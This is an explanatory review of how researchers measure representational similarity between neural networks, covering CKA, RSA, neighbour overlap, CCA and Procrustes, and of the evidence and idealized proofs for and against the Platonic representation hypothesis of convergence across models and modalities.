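# Representational Convergence Across Neural Network Architectures and Training Methods

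## What does it mean for two networks to represent things alike, and how is it measured?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers the previous layer produced. A layer's activations for an input are its representation of that input. Representational convergence means that independently trained networks come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when they differ in architecture (the arrangement of their layers and connections), training data or training method.

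Researchers have found considerable similarity between networks' representations, and some hold that it grows as models improve. Others attribute part of the growth to how people measure it. The dispute matters because interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network stand for, often study one network at a time. Their findings would apply much more widely if other networks represented their inputs in the same way. The strength of the evidence also differs between comparisons within a single modality (a kind of data, such as text or images) and comparisons across modalities, such as between a network that reads captions and one that processes the photographs they describe.

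The question of whether two systems represent things alike is much older than neural networks. The review *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces it to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experienced colour differently. Researchers cannot compare two people's experiences directly, but they can check whether objects that are alike for one person are also alike for the other. Shepard and Chipman applied this idea in psychology in 1970. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and other neuroscientists used a version of it to compare the visual cortex of humans and monkeys, and several measures that machine-learning researchers now use rest on the same idea.

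### Why the numbers do not line up

To compare two layers, a researcher feeds the same n inputs to both networks and records the activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation of the inputs as the matrix of these activations, with one row for each input and one column for each unit (neuron). X denotes the matrix from one network, which has p columns, and Y denotes the matrix from the other, which has q columns.

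Subtracting Y from X doesn't work when their widths, p and q, differ. For example, BERT, a family of language models, has a base version with 768 units per layer and a medium version with 512. Even with equal widths, subtraction would not help much, because ordinary training doesn't give units roles based on their position, so unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other.

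Two networks can compute the same output from representations that differ by more than the order of their units. Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product XW unchanged. The network's output therefore stays the same, though every number in the representation may change. A rotation is one such A. If the distribution of a network's random starting weights is rotationally symmetric, as the usual Gaussian is, training with rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training without the rotation. The axes a network ends up with are therefore largely a matter of chance.

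A similarity measure has to ignore some differences between representations, and researchers have to choose which. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists six groups of transformations that researchers commonly ignore, from reordering units, through rotations and uniform rescaling, to any affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A measure is invariant to a group if applying any transformation from that group leaves the score unchanged. A measure can also ignore too much. For example, some word embeddings have axes that run between readable opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these embeddings mixes the axes and destroys the readability that made them useful, so it makes little sense to count a rotated copy as equivalent.

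### Five senses of "alike"

Someone who claims that two networks represent things alike may mean any of five things. Roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

- The networks have the same outputs. Given the same inputs they return the same answers, and nothing inside them need match.
- They have the same neighbours. The inputs that lie closest to a given input in one representation also lie closest to it in the other.
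- They have the same distances. The whole layout matches, near and far, up to a rotation and a change of overall scale.
- They have the same features. A feature is a direction or unit in a representation that responds to an identifiable property of the input, for instance that a text is in French.
- They have the same circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation, so the networks would share their working as well as their intermediate results.

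The five senses are ordered only loosely by logical strength. Matching distances guarantee matching neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues observe that networks whose outputs differ must also differ inside at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Networks with the same outputs, however, can have quite different representations. No such implication holds between distances and features. For example, two networks can share every feature and still disagree about which inputs are close together, because the features have different strengths. The later sections test the five senses separately because networks can match in one sense but not another. The measures that follow concern neighbours and distances, which require only activations.

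### The kernel and the main measures

Comparing pairs of inputs avoids the problem of mismatched units. For each network, the similarities between its representations of every pair of inputs form an n × n table called the kernel, or Gram matrix. If similarity is measured by the dot product, the table is K = XXᵀ, and its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the representations of inputs i and j. Both networks yield n × n tables with the rows in the same order, even if their layers have different widths. Rotating or reflecting the representations doesn't change K, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation or reflection Q.

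Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for the agreement between two kernels. First subtract from each column of X and Y its mean over the inputs, so that a constant shift makes no difference. Then treat each kernel as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the dot-product kernel this gives linear CKA:

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

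Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly a unit of one network varies together with a unit of the other. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, which also equals the overlap between the two kernels. Because it sums over all pairs of units, linear CKA doesn't require matching units between the networks. The score stays the same if the units are rotated, reflected or reordered, or if all activations are multiplied by one positive constant, but it can change if the activations are stretched along a single direction.

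The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, one alternative to the dot product, is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A small bandwidth σ makes the comparison local. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work used the linear version.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a 2008 method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists of distances. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses the Pearson correlation, and other studies use rank correlations. Rescaling all the distances in a network or adding the same constant to each one doesn't change the correlation, so only the pattern of larger and smaller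 distances matters.

Neighbour overlap, also known as mutual kNN, is more local. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, count how many inputs appear in both sets, and divide by k:

neighbour overlap = average over i of |Nₖ(i, X) ∩ Nₖ(i, Y)| / k

The score depends only on which points are the k nearest neighbours, not on how near they are or how the points farther away are arranged. Jaccard similarity is closely related, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two sets' union instead of by k.

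Methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) look for a weighted combination of units in each network such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then for another such pair uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on. The score is an average of these correlations. It is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, which is a great deal to discount. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Two refinements, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), drop or downweight the less important directions. The Procrustes distance instead looks for the single rotation that brings X as close as possible to Y, and takes the squared distance that remains:

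Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊

where ‖·‖₊, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Lower means more alike. After scaling X and Y to unit norm, the distance lies between 0 and 2.

### A worked example

A network's two-unit layer maps four inputs, A, B, C and D, to the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Each unit's mean activation is zero, so the activations need no centering. The first row of the kernel contains the dot products of A's activations with those of A, B, C and D, which are 5, 3, −3 and −5. The other rows contain the same numbers in other orders.

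Suppose another network has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with the inputs at (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). Every coordinate has changed, but the kernel is the same, so CKA is 1. The distances are also the same, so each input keeps its nearest neighbour (A with B, C with D), and neighbour overlap with k = 1 is also 1.

Suppose another network places A, B, C and D at (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). These are the same four positions as in the rotated copy, but the inputs are assigned to them differently. Relative to the original, the first coordinate has halved and the second has doubled. The first row of its kernel is 5, −3, 3, −5. Multiplying this kernel by the original entry by entry and summing gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32 for the first row and 128 over all four rows. The same calculation for each kernel with itself gives 272, so CKA = 128/272 = 8/17, about 0.47.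 The formula in terms of units gives the same result. All three matrices in it are diagonal. XᵀY has 8 and 8 on its diagonal, for a squared norm of 128, while XᵀX and YᵀY each have 16 and 4, for a norm of √272.

Neighbour overlap falls to 0 because stretching changes every input's nearest neighbour. A's nearest neighbour was B, at distance 2. In the stretched copy, B is at distance 4 and A's nearest neighbour is C, at distance 2.

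| Measure | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RSA (Pearson, Euclidean distances) | 1 | −0.16 |
| Procrustes distance, unit norm (0 is identical) | 0 | 0.4 |

All five measures agree about the rotated copy, but their scores for the stretched copy range from perfect agreement to none because they measure different kinds of similarity. The stretched copy still has one direction that separates A and B from C and D and another that separates A and C from B and D, so a later layer could read off exactly the same properties as from the original, and CCA captures this. The stretched copy therefore matches the original completely in its features but not at all in its neighbours.

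### How CKA became the standard measure

Before 2019, researchers using other comparison methods had suggested that two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, had little in common in their intermediate layers. Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault and proposed a sanity check. They would train several networks of the same design from different starting weights and, for each layer of one network, find the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, that should be the layer at the same position.

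One test used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Linear CKA matched a layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another 99.3% of the time. The rate was between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA-based measures and 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts each unit of one network from the units of the other. The differences were much smaller on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Every measure did better than chance on them, and an RBF version of CKA and one version of CCA did slightly better than the rest.

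The reason for CKA's success becomes visible on splitting each representation into its principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary, ordered from most variation to least. Write λᵢ for the amount of variation along component i of X, μⱼ for the amount along component j of Y, and uᵢ and vⱼ for the corresponding unit vectors, which record how the inputs spread out along each component. Then

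linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The mean squared CCA correlation is the same kind of sum as CKA but without the weights λ and μ, so a component that carries almost no variation counts as much as the largest one. Small components differ a lot from one training run to the next, while the large ones, which get nearly all the weight in CKA, are much more stable.

Using this measure, the group reported that wider networks had more similar representations than narrow ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related set with more categories, had similar representations in the early layers and less similar ones in the later layers. The similarity was confined to few dimensions, though. In the last layer before the output, the part that two CIFAR-10 networks shared had roughly ten dimensions, the number of categories they had learned to tell apart.

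The sanity check also assumes that corresponding layers of two such networks are alike, and that a measure that does not find them alike is flawed. This is reasonable for networks that differ only in their random seeds. For networks with different architectures, whether the layers are alike is still in dispute, so nobody knows in advance what a good measure should find.

### Where CKA goes wrong

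The weighting that makes CKA stable across training runs also hides real differences. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the principal components of a BERT layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models with different random seeds. On the last layer, CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

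PWCCA's sensitivity also had a drawback. It put layer 7 of one BERT model farther from layer 7 of a model with another seed than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues then built benchmarks with 30,480 examples in all and scored the measures by how well their distances tracked differences in what the representations could do. They could compute PWCCA only for the 3,740 language examples, because the image networks' layers had more units than there were inputs. On language models the average rank correlations were similar, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes for its consistency, since CKA and PWCCA each led on some tasks and fell behind on others. None of the three did well on the hardest tests, which concerned accuracy on unusual inputs. The researchers also softened their starting intuition that a measure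 should ignore the random seed, because the variation between seeds partly reflected real differences in performance.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found a different problem. Take a representation, keep a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and slide all the others a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

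[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of the unmoved inputs‖² / mean of ‖x‖² over all inputs] × √d

where d is the effective number of dimensions that the original representation occupies. When a single input out of n is the odd one out, the leading factor is about 1/n. With tens of thousands of inputs, one outlier that has moved far enough can drag the score close to zero although every other point is exactly where it was.

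A shift like this may not change what a network does, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to the shift. Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of a subset of images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that crossed no boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted representations quickly fell to 0, but the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both. The researchers concede that a single image's representation had to be moved a long distance before CKA collapsed.

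They then retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while changing the grid of CKA values between all pairs of its layers. In one version, the first and last layers scored as very similar, and in another, every layer scored as unlike the others as possible. Both versions had 85.4% accuracy. They could also make the grid form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. High scores can mislead as well. In the early layers, a normally trained network scored fairly high against both a network that had memorised random labels and an untrained one, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike and were not equally useful.

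CKA can still be useful despite these problems. Optimising a network specifically to break a score will generally succeed, but ordinary training does not do this. Davari and colleagues write that many applications may never encounter these transformations. They are most worried about models whose training nobody controlled or documented, such as open models downloaded from the internet, and they recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. A score like CKA also does not establish whether one network could use another's activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined pairs of networks with a small trained connecting layer and found that CKA values did not reliably indicate how well the combined network performed.

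### Choosing a measure

The broadest comparison of measures so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data made of nodes and links). Two of its six tests check whether differences in similarity correlate with differences in accuracy or individual predictions among networks that vary only in random seed. The other four check whether a measure can separate groups that should be distinguishable, such as networks trained on true and on randomised labels, or nearby and distant layers of the same network. No measure won overall. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, and RSA did not stand out in general. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues suggest CKA or distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for vision models and neighbour-based measures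 for graphs. Two Procrustes variants that differ only in how they preprocess the activations gave substantially different results, so papers need to report their preprocessing as well as their measure. All of the tests used classifiers, and all except the layer comparison used only the last layer, so it is unclear how well the rankings apply to the middle layers of a large language model.

Later work has not identified a single best measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces new measures and tests them on the same benchmark, but still describes performance as very task-dependent. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) argues that RSA, CKA and linear prediction are not interchangeable, and proposes combining them.

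The reason for choosing a measure can bias a study of convergence. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks measures by how cleanly they separate families of models, and finds that stricter ones, which allow fewer transformations when aligning two representations, separate them better. The paper acknowledges that networks from different families may sometimes converge. A researcher who chose a measure because it keeps families apart, and then used it to ask whether families converge, would have biased the result towards "no". Choosing one because it finds identical networks alike may bias the result the other way. It is safer to decide whether the claim is about neighbours or distances, and to use a measure that responds to that relation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that an increase in one score does not by itself imply convergence in every aspect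 of the geometry.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilized with 10,000 images, while a version with a very local RBF kernel needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were chosen. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that raw scores can also be biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions. One proposed remedy is null calibration, which rescales a score against scores from shuffled inputs.

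*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its three measures ranked twenty-seven representations similarly and roughly agreed on the size of a gap linked to pre-training. Changing the mix of inputs shifted that gap by more than its own size. The agreement between measures fits poorly with the benchmark results, where measures often disagreed, and three measures on twenty-seven representations are a small sample from which to conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters. Still, researchers choose the inputs before they apply any measure, and no property of the measure can correct an unbalanced choice. The paper recommends that researchers report their inputs by category, state and vary the rule used to select them, and either compare networks at matching depth or disclose that they did not.

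## What is the Platonic representation hypothesis, and why might networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow larger and more capable, they measure the similarity between inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when their architectures, training objectives and kinds of data differ. They conjecture that the networks are approaching a single representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data that captures how likely events are and which events occur together.

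The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene. With enough data, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text would then both end up representing the scene itself.

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues described part of this idea as an "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues add a claim about what the shared representation is, which they relate to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth. This makes the hypothesis easier to disprove than the claim that networks are similar. Evidence that networks are similar but not becoming more so would count against it,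 as would evidence that they are growing more alike because they all absorb the same quirks of the same datasets.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that when models trained on the same data have similar representations, the similarity may reflect only that data. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, and similarity between models trained on different modalities is stronger still.

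Huh and colleagues labelled the conference version a position paper, and much of it draws on other people's results. It also lists testable consequences. If one representation serves every modality, training on images should improve a language model, and a simple function should be able to translate one network's representations into another's. Larger models should also make fewer false statements, provided that their training data are varied and lose little information about the world.

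### The two experiments

The vision experiment covered 78 networks. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained by several methods. Sixty were convolutional networks (ResNets) trained on a wide range of real and synthetic image collections by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of inputs that belong together from random pairs. The last network had random weights.

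To measure competence, the group trained a linear classifier on each network's representations for each of the 19 tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). A network "solved" a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 networks. The group then binned the networks by VTAB performance and calculated the average neighbour overlap within each bin, using k = 10 and 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Networks that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another's.

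This fits the Anna Karenina scenario, but the design doesn't separate the effect of competence from the effects of its likely causes, such as training data. Many of the ResNets were trained on synthetic images. A network trained on unusual images will probably do badly on ordinary tasks and also differ from other networks. The weak networks may therefore disagree because their training sets were so varied.

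The cross-modal experiment compared five vision models with 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine. The vision models processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, the language models processed their captions, and the group measured neighbour overlap, again with k = 10. To get one vector per caption, they averaged a layer's activations over the caption's tokens (words or pieces of words), because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They calculated the overlap for every pair of language and vision layers and kept the highest score.

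Overlap rose roughly linearly with the language models' skill, measured by how well each model predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. Overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with captions, but it fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. Two unrelated representations would share about 0.1 of every ten, so the overlap is far above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise around a strong underlying agreement or reflects major unexplained differences. Keeping the highest of many scores also raises the result, which is one of several points that later re-analyses of these data address.

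The trend also depends on the measure. The group first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that a measure need not capture exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. With a local version of CKA, the trend was clearest when they compared few neighbours and became less conclusive as they included more. In terms of the five senses of "alike", their evidence supports convergence in neighbours much better than convergence in distances.

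Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas most data has aspects that don't translate into another medium. In one of their own tests, the researchers used a language model to shorten long image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer descriptions aligned better with the images. The hypothesis predicts this if captions are incomplete views of a scene, but the result also supports Efros's point that the alignment score depends on how much information the chosen captions and images share.

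### Three pressures toward convergence

Training usually looks for a function f that solves

minimise E[L(f, x)] + R(f), over all f in F

where L is the error on an input x, E is the average over the training data, F is the set of functions the architecture can express, and R is a preference for some solutions over others, which may be explicit or a side effect of training. Huh and colleagues locate a pressure toward convergence in each of the three parts.

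The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the error term. Each training example and task constrains the representation, and fewer representations satisfy many constraints than satisfy a few. Predicting the next word in internet text amounts to a very large number of tasks, so if the hypothesis is right, few representations should let a language model do it well.

The argument assumes that constraints on a network's answers also constrain its representations, but they do so only in part. As the previous section explained, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map applied to a layer's activations, so a network that solves a thousand tasks could solve all of them with very different distances between its representations of inputs. A set of solutions can also shrink while the remaining solutions stay far apart. The argument further requires the models to share tasks. Huh and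 colleagues concede that a system for predicting protein structures and one for following lanes on a motorway may have little in common, and that a specialised system may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

The capacity hypothesis concerns F, the set of functions a network can express. If an optimal representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so large networks should approach the same optimum even if their architectures differ. This argument assumes that there is only one optimum, that training gets close to it, and that networks with near-optimal performance have representations close to the optimal one. Research on identifiability, which studies what a training objective determines about a model's internals, has tested the last assumption directly.

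Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models in which the probability of output y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. Language models and ordinary classifiers have this form. By an established theorem, if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, so f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A.

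Nearly identical behaviour does not guarantee that two models' representations are linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues construct a model in which each input's representation points most closely towards the vector for its correct output. They then build a second model by shuffling the positions of the output vectors and moving the input representations with them. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the correct answers and the difference between their probabilities shrinks to zero, but there may still be no linear map between their representations. The loss is lower when a classifier puts cats far from the boundary with other categories, but once it does so, the loss barely depends on whether the neighbouring category is dogs or trucks.

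In practice, too, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well, but some had substantially different representations, so near-optimal performance does not guarantee convergence. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar representations on synthetic data, which supports the capacity hypothesis as an observed tendency. The cause would then have to be something about how wide networks learn.

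Even the exact theorem guarantees less than the hypothesis requires, because a linear map can change every input's nearest neighbour, as the stretched copy in the earlier example showed. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for earlier layers, that they are nearly determined up to rigid transformations, which preserve distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its proponents specify which transformations to ignore. If they ignore every invertible linear map, wide layers match trivially on few inputs, as Kornblith and colleagues proved. If they ignore only distance-preserving maps, models of different widths and objectives generally cannot match.

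The simplicity bias hypothesis concerns R, the regularisation term. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with size. They attribute this bias partly to explicit techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and partly to training itself. It would produce convergence only if different architectures favour the same kind of simplicity. That convergence would be Platonic only if the simplest fit also reflects the world, rather than a shortcut that happens to work on the training data.

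Not every such preference helps networks converge. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study a simplified network in which training produces perfect alignment, and show that weight decay destroys this alignment. Weight decay spreads the computation evenly over the layers, so each layer keeps part of the particular form in which the network received its input. Two networks that receive their input in different forms therefore end up with different hidden representations.

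Huh and colleagues also mention causes of convergence unrelated to the structure of the world, such as researchers' shared preferences and the hardware available to them.

### Contrastive learners and pointwise mutual information

The three pressures don't determine what the networks would converge to, so Huh and colleagues derive an answer for one idealized kind of learner. In their model, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and a network sees an observation of each event, such as an image. Let P(a) be the frequency of observation a, and let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations made close together in time are a and b.

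A contrastive learner receives a pair of observations. With probability p the pair comes from nearby times (a positive pair), and otherwise its members are drawn independently (a negative pair). The learner has to tell which. It scores the pair by the dot product f(a) · f(b) and converts the score into a probability, treating the score as the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. The best possible score is therefore the true log odds. By Bayes' rule these are

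log [ p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b)) ] = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance, zero if they are independent, and negative if they tend to avoid each other. The second term is a constant c, so an ideal learner satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

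The left side is an entry of the network's kernel, so apart from the constant, the kernel is a table of how strongly each pair of observations is associated. InfoNCE, a widely used alternative objective in which the learner has to pick the true partner out of several candidates, leads to the same kernel up to a constant and a scale.

Such an f need not exist. A table K of dot products is always positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀKv is never negative for any vector v. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table plus some constant has this property if the PMI values of different events lie close together and every event co-occurs with itself often enough. They acknowledge that the condition is somewhat strict. The required self-co-occurrence grows exponentially with the number of events, unless the spread of the PMI values shrinks to match.

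Up to this point the argument concerns one modality, and any two ideal learners of that modality have the same kernel. To extend it across modalities, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, so that each event produces exactly one image and each image comes from exactly one event. The probability of seeing two images together then equals the probability of the two events happening together. If captions are also one-to-one with events, the same holds for them. Images, captions and events all have the same PMI table, and

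f_image(a) · f_image(b) − c_image = PMI(event a, event b) = f_text(a) · f_text(b) − c_text

Suppose, for example, that four equally common events, A, B, C and D, form two groups, A with B and C with D. Each ordered combination of events from the same group, including an event with itself, occurs as a positive pair with probability 0.1, and each combination from different groups with probability 0.025. Two independent draws produce each combination with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The PMI is therefore log(0.1/0.0625) = 0.47 within a group and log(0.025/0.0625) = −0.92 across groups. Adding c = 0.22 turns these into 0.69 and −0.69. A representation with a single number per event, 0.83 for A and B and −0.83 for C and D, reproduces these values exactly as products. Two modalities that each distinguish all four events would both lead to this representation, up to a change of sign.

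Now suppose that the captions use the same words for B and C. The shared caption has frequency 0.5 and co-occurs with A with probability 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125, so its PMI with A is log(0.125 / (0.25 × 0.5)) = 0. In the images, A appears with B more often than chance and with C less often, but in the captions both relationships disappear. A larger text model cannot recover the difference, because the captions don't contain it. The merged table also fails the positive semidefinite condition for any constant, so no text representation reproduces it exactly.

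Real captions also violate the assumption in the other direction, since one photograph can have many correct captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information two modalities share and the capacity of each model together limit how well the models can align.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tested the PMI idea on colour. It estimated how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, then arranged the colours to place pairs with high PMI close together. This arrangement, and similar ones built from two language models' representations of 20 colour words, roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. Colour suits the assumption unusually well, because a colour word and a patch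 of pixels can refer to nearly the same thing.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise four problems with PMI as the explanation for real networks:

- The PMI table may differ between training datasets and between modalities.
- Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the table covers billions of data points. The kernel could match it only if the table had a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. They also consider the positive semidefinite condition unjustified.
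- CLIP and similar models learn a scaling factor, the temperature, during training. This changes the optimal solution, and the kernel no longer equals PMI plus a constant.
- It is unclear what the derivation implies for language models and other networks that do not learn contrastively.

The last point matters most for the evidence, since the text models in the 2024 experiment were all trained to predict the next word.

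### Proofs of convergence in idealized models

Later researchers have proved convergence for other simplified learners, and each proof identifies a different cause. Ziyin and Chuang analyse a chain of trainable weight matrices W₁ to W_D between two fixed, invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a network:

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x

Two such networks may have different depths, widths and fixed matrices. Each also receives the inputs through its own invertible transformation, which stands for its modality. Both learn the same noisy linear target.

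The lowest possible error fixes the product of the trainable matrices but not the individual matrices. Because the next layer can again undo any invertible map, almost all of the optimal solutions are unaligned. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates the weights in finite steps on small batches of data. Earlier work showed that this is approximately the same as minimising

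average loss + η × average squared size of the gradient

where η is the learning rate. Among solutions with equal loss, the extra term favours those with small gradients. The smallest gradients occur when each layer's activations and the gradients at that layer vary in proportion to each other. Together with the fixed product, this balance determines each representation up to a rotation and a scale, and the result depends on neither the fixed matrices nor the transformation of the inputs. Every layer of one network therefore aligns perfectly with every layer of the other.

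The cause is SGD's consistent way of selecting among the optimal solutions. The three pressures do not explain it, because all of these solutions compute the same function and so do not differ in capacity, in the tasks they solve or in the simplicity of that function.

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result. These include weight decay, giving the two networks different transformations of the labels, and giving each network's inputs features that the other's lack. A network trained on images and one trained on text meet the last two conditions, which may partly explain why alignment is weak in practice. Bangachev and colleagues object that the model is too simple, because a network whose layers all have the same representation up to rotation and scale is equivalent to one with a single layer.

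*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a result about methods closer to those used in practice. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar representations to both inputs in a positive pair, with an extra term that prevents it from mapping every input to the same point. The proof assumes that no two states of the world look the same within a modality, so replacing photographs with captions only relabels the states. If the positive pairs also connect the same states in both modalities, a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions solve the same optimisation problem. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, both networks learn the same representation up to rotation.

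The choice of positive pairs is the important variable here. Two crops of one photograph share a viewpoint and lighting, and two fragments of one caption share its wording. A network trained on such pairs may use some of its dimensions for these details, which have no counterpart in the other modality. Two captions of one photograph by different people share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-word prediction resembles the less useful training on fragments of one caption, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation in the same style.

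They tested this by training text networks on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, five per photograph, and comparing them with a separately trained image network on 1,000 test pairs. Neighbour overlap was 0.062 when the positive pairs were different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 when they were fragments of one caption, and 0.042 for next-word prediction (chance is 0.01). In a larger experiment on text attached to web images, training on different descriptions of the same image reached an overlap of 0.109 with the vision model DINOv2 after 21.6 million samples. Next-word prediction on the same corpus needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111.

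A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on 900 million samples in the same way, reached 0.184. The best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. This comparison is less controlled, because the small network learned from descriptions of images, many of them written by an image-captioning model, while the language model learned mostly from general text. Grouping the descriptions by image also uses information about the images, although the text network never sees any. Still, the experiments on a common corpus are evidence that scale alone does not determine alignment, although the capacity and multitask arguments might suggest that it does.

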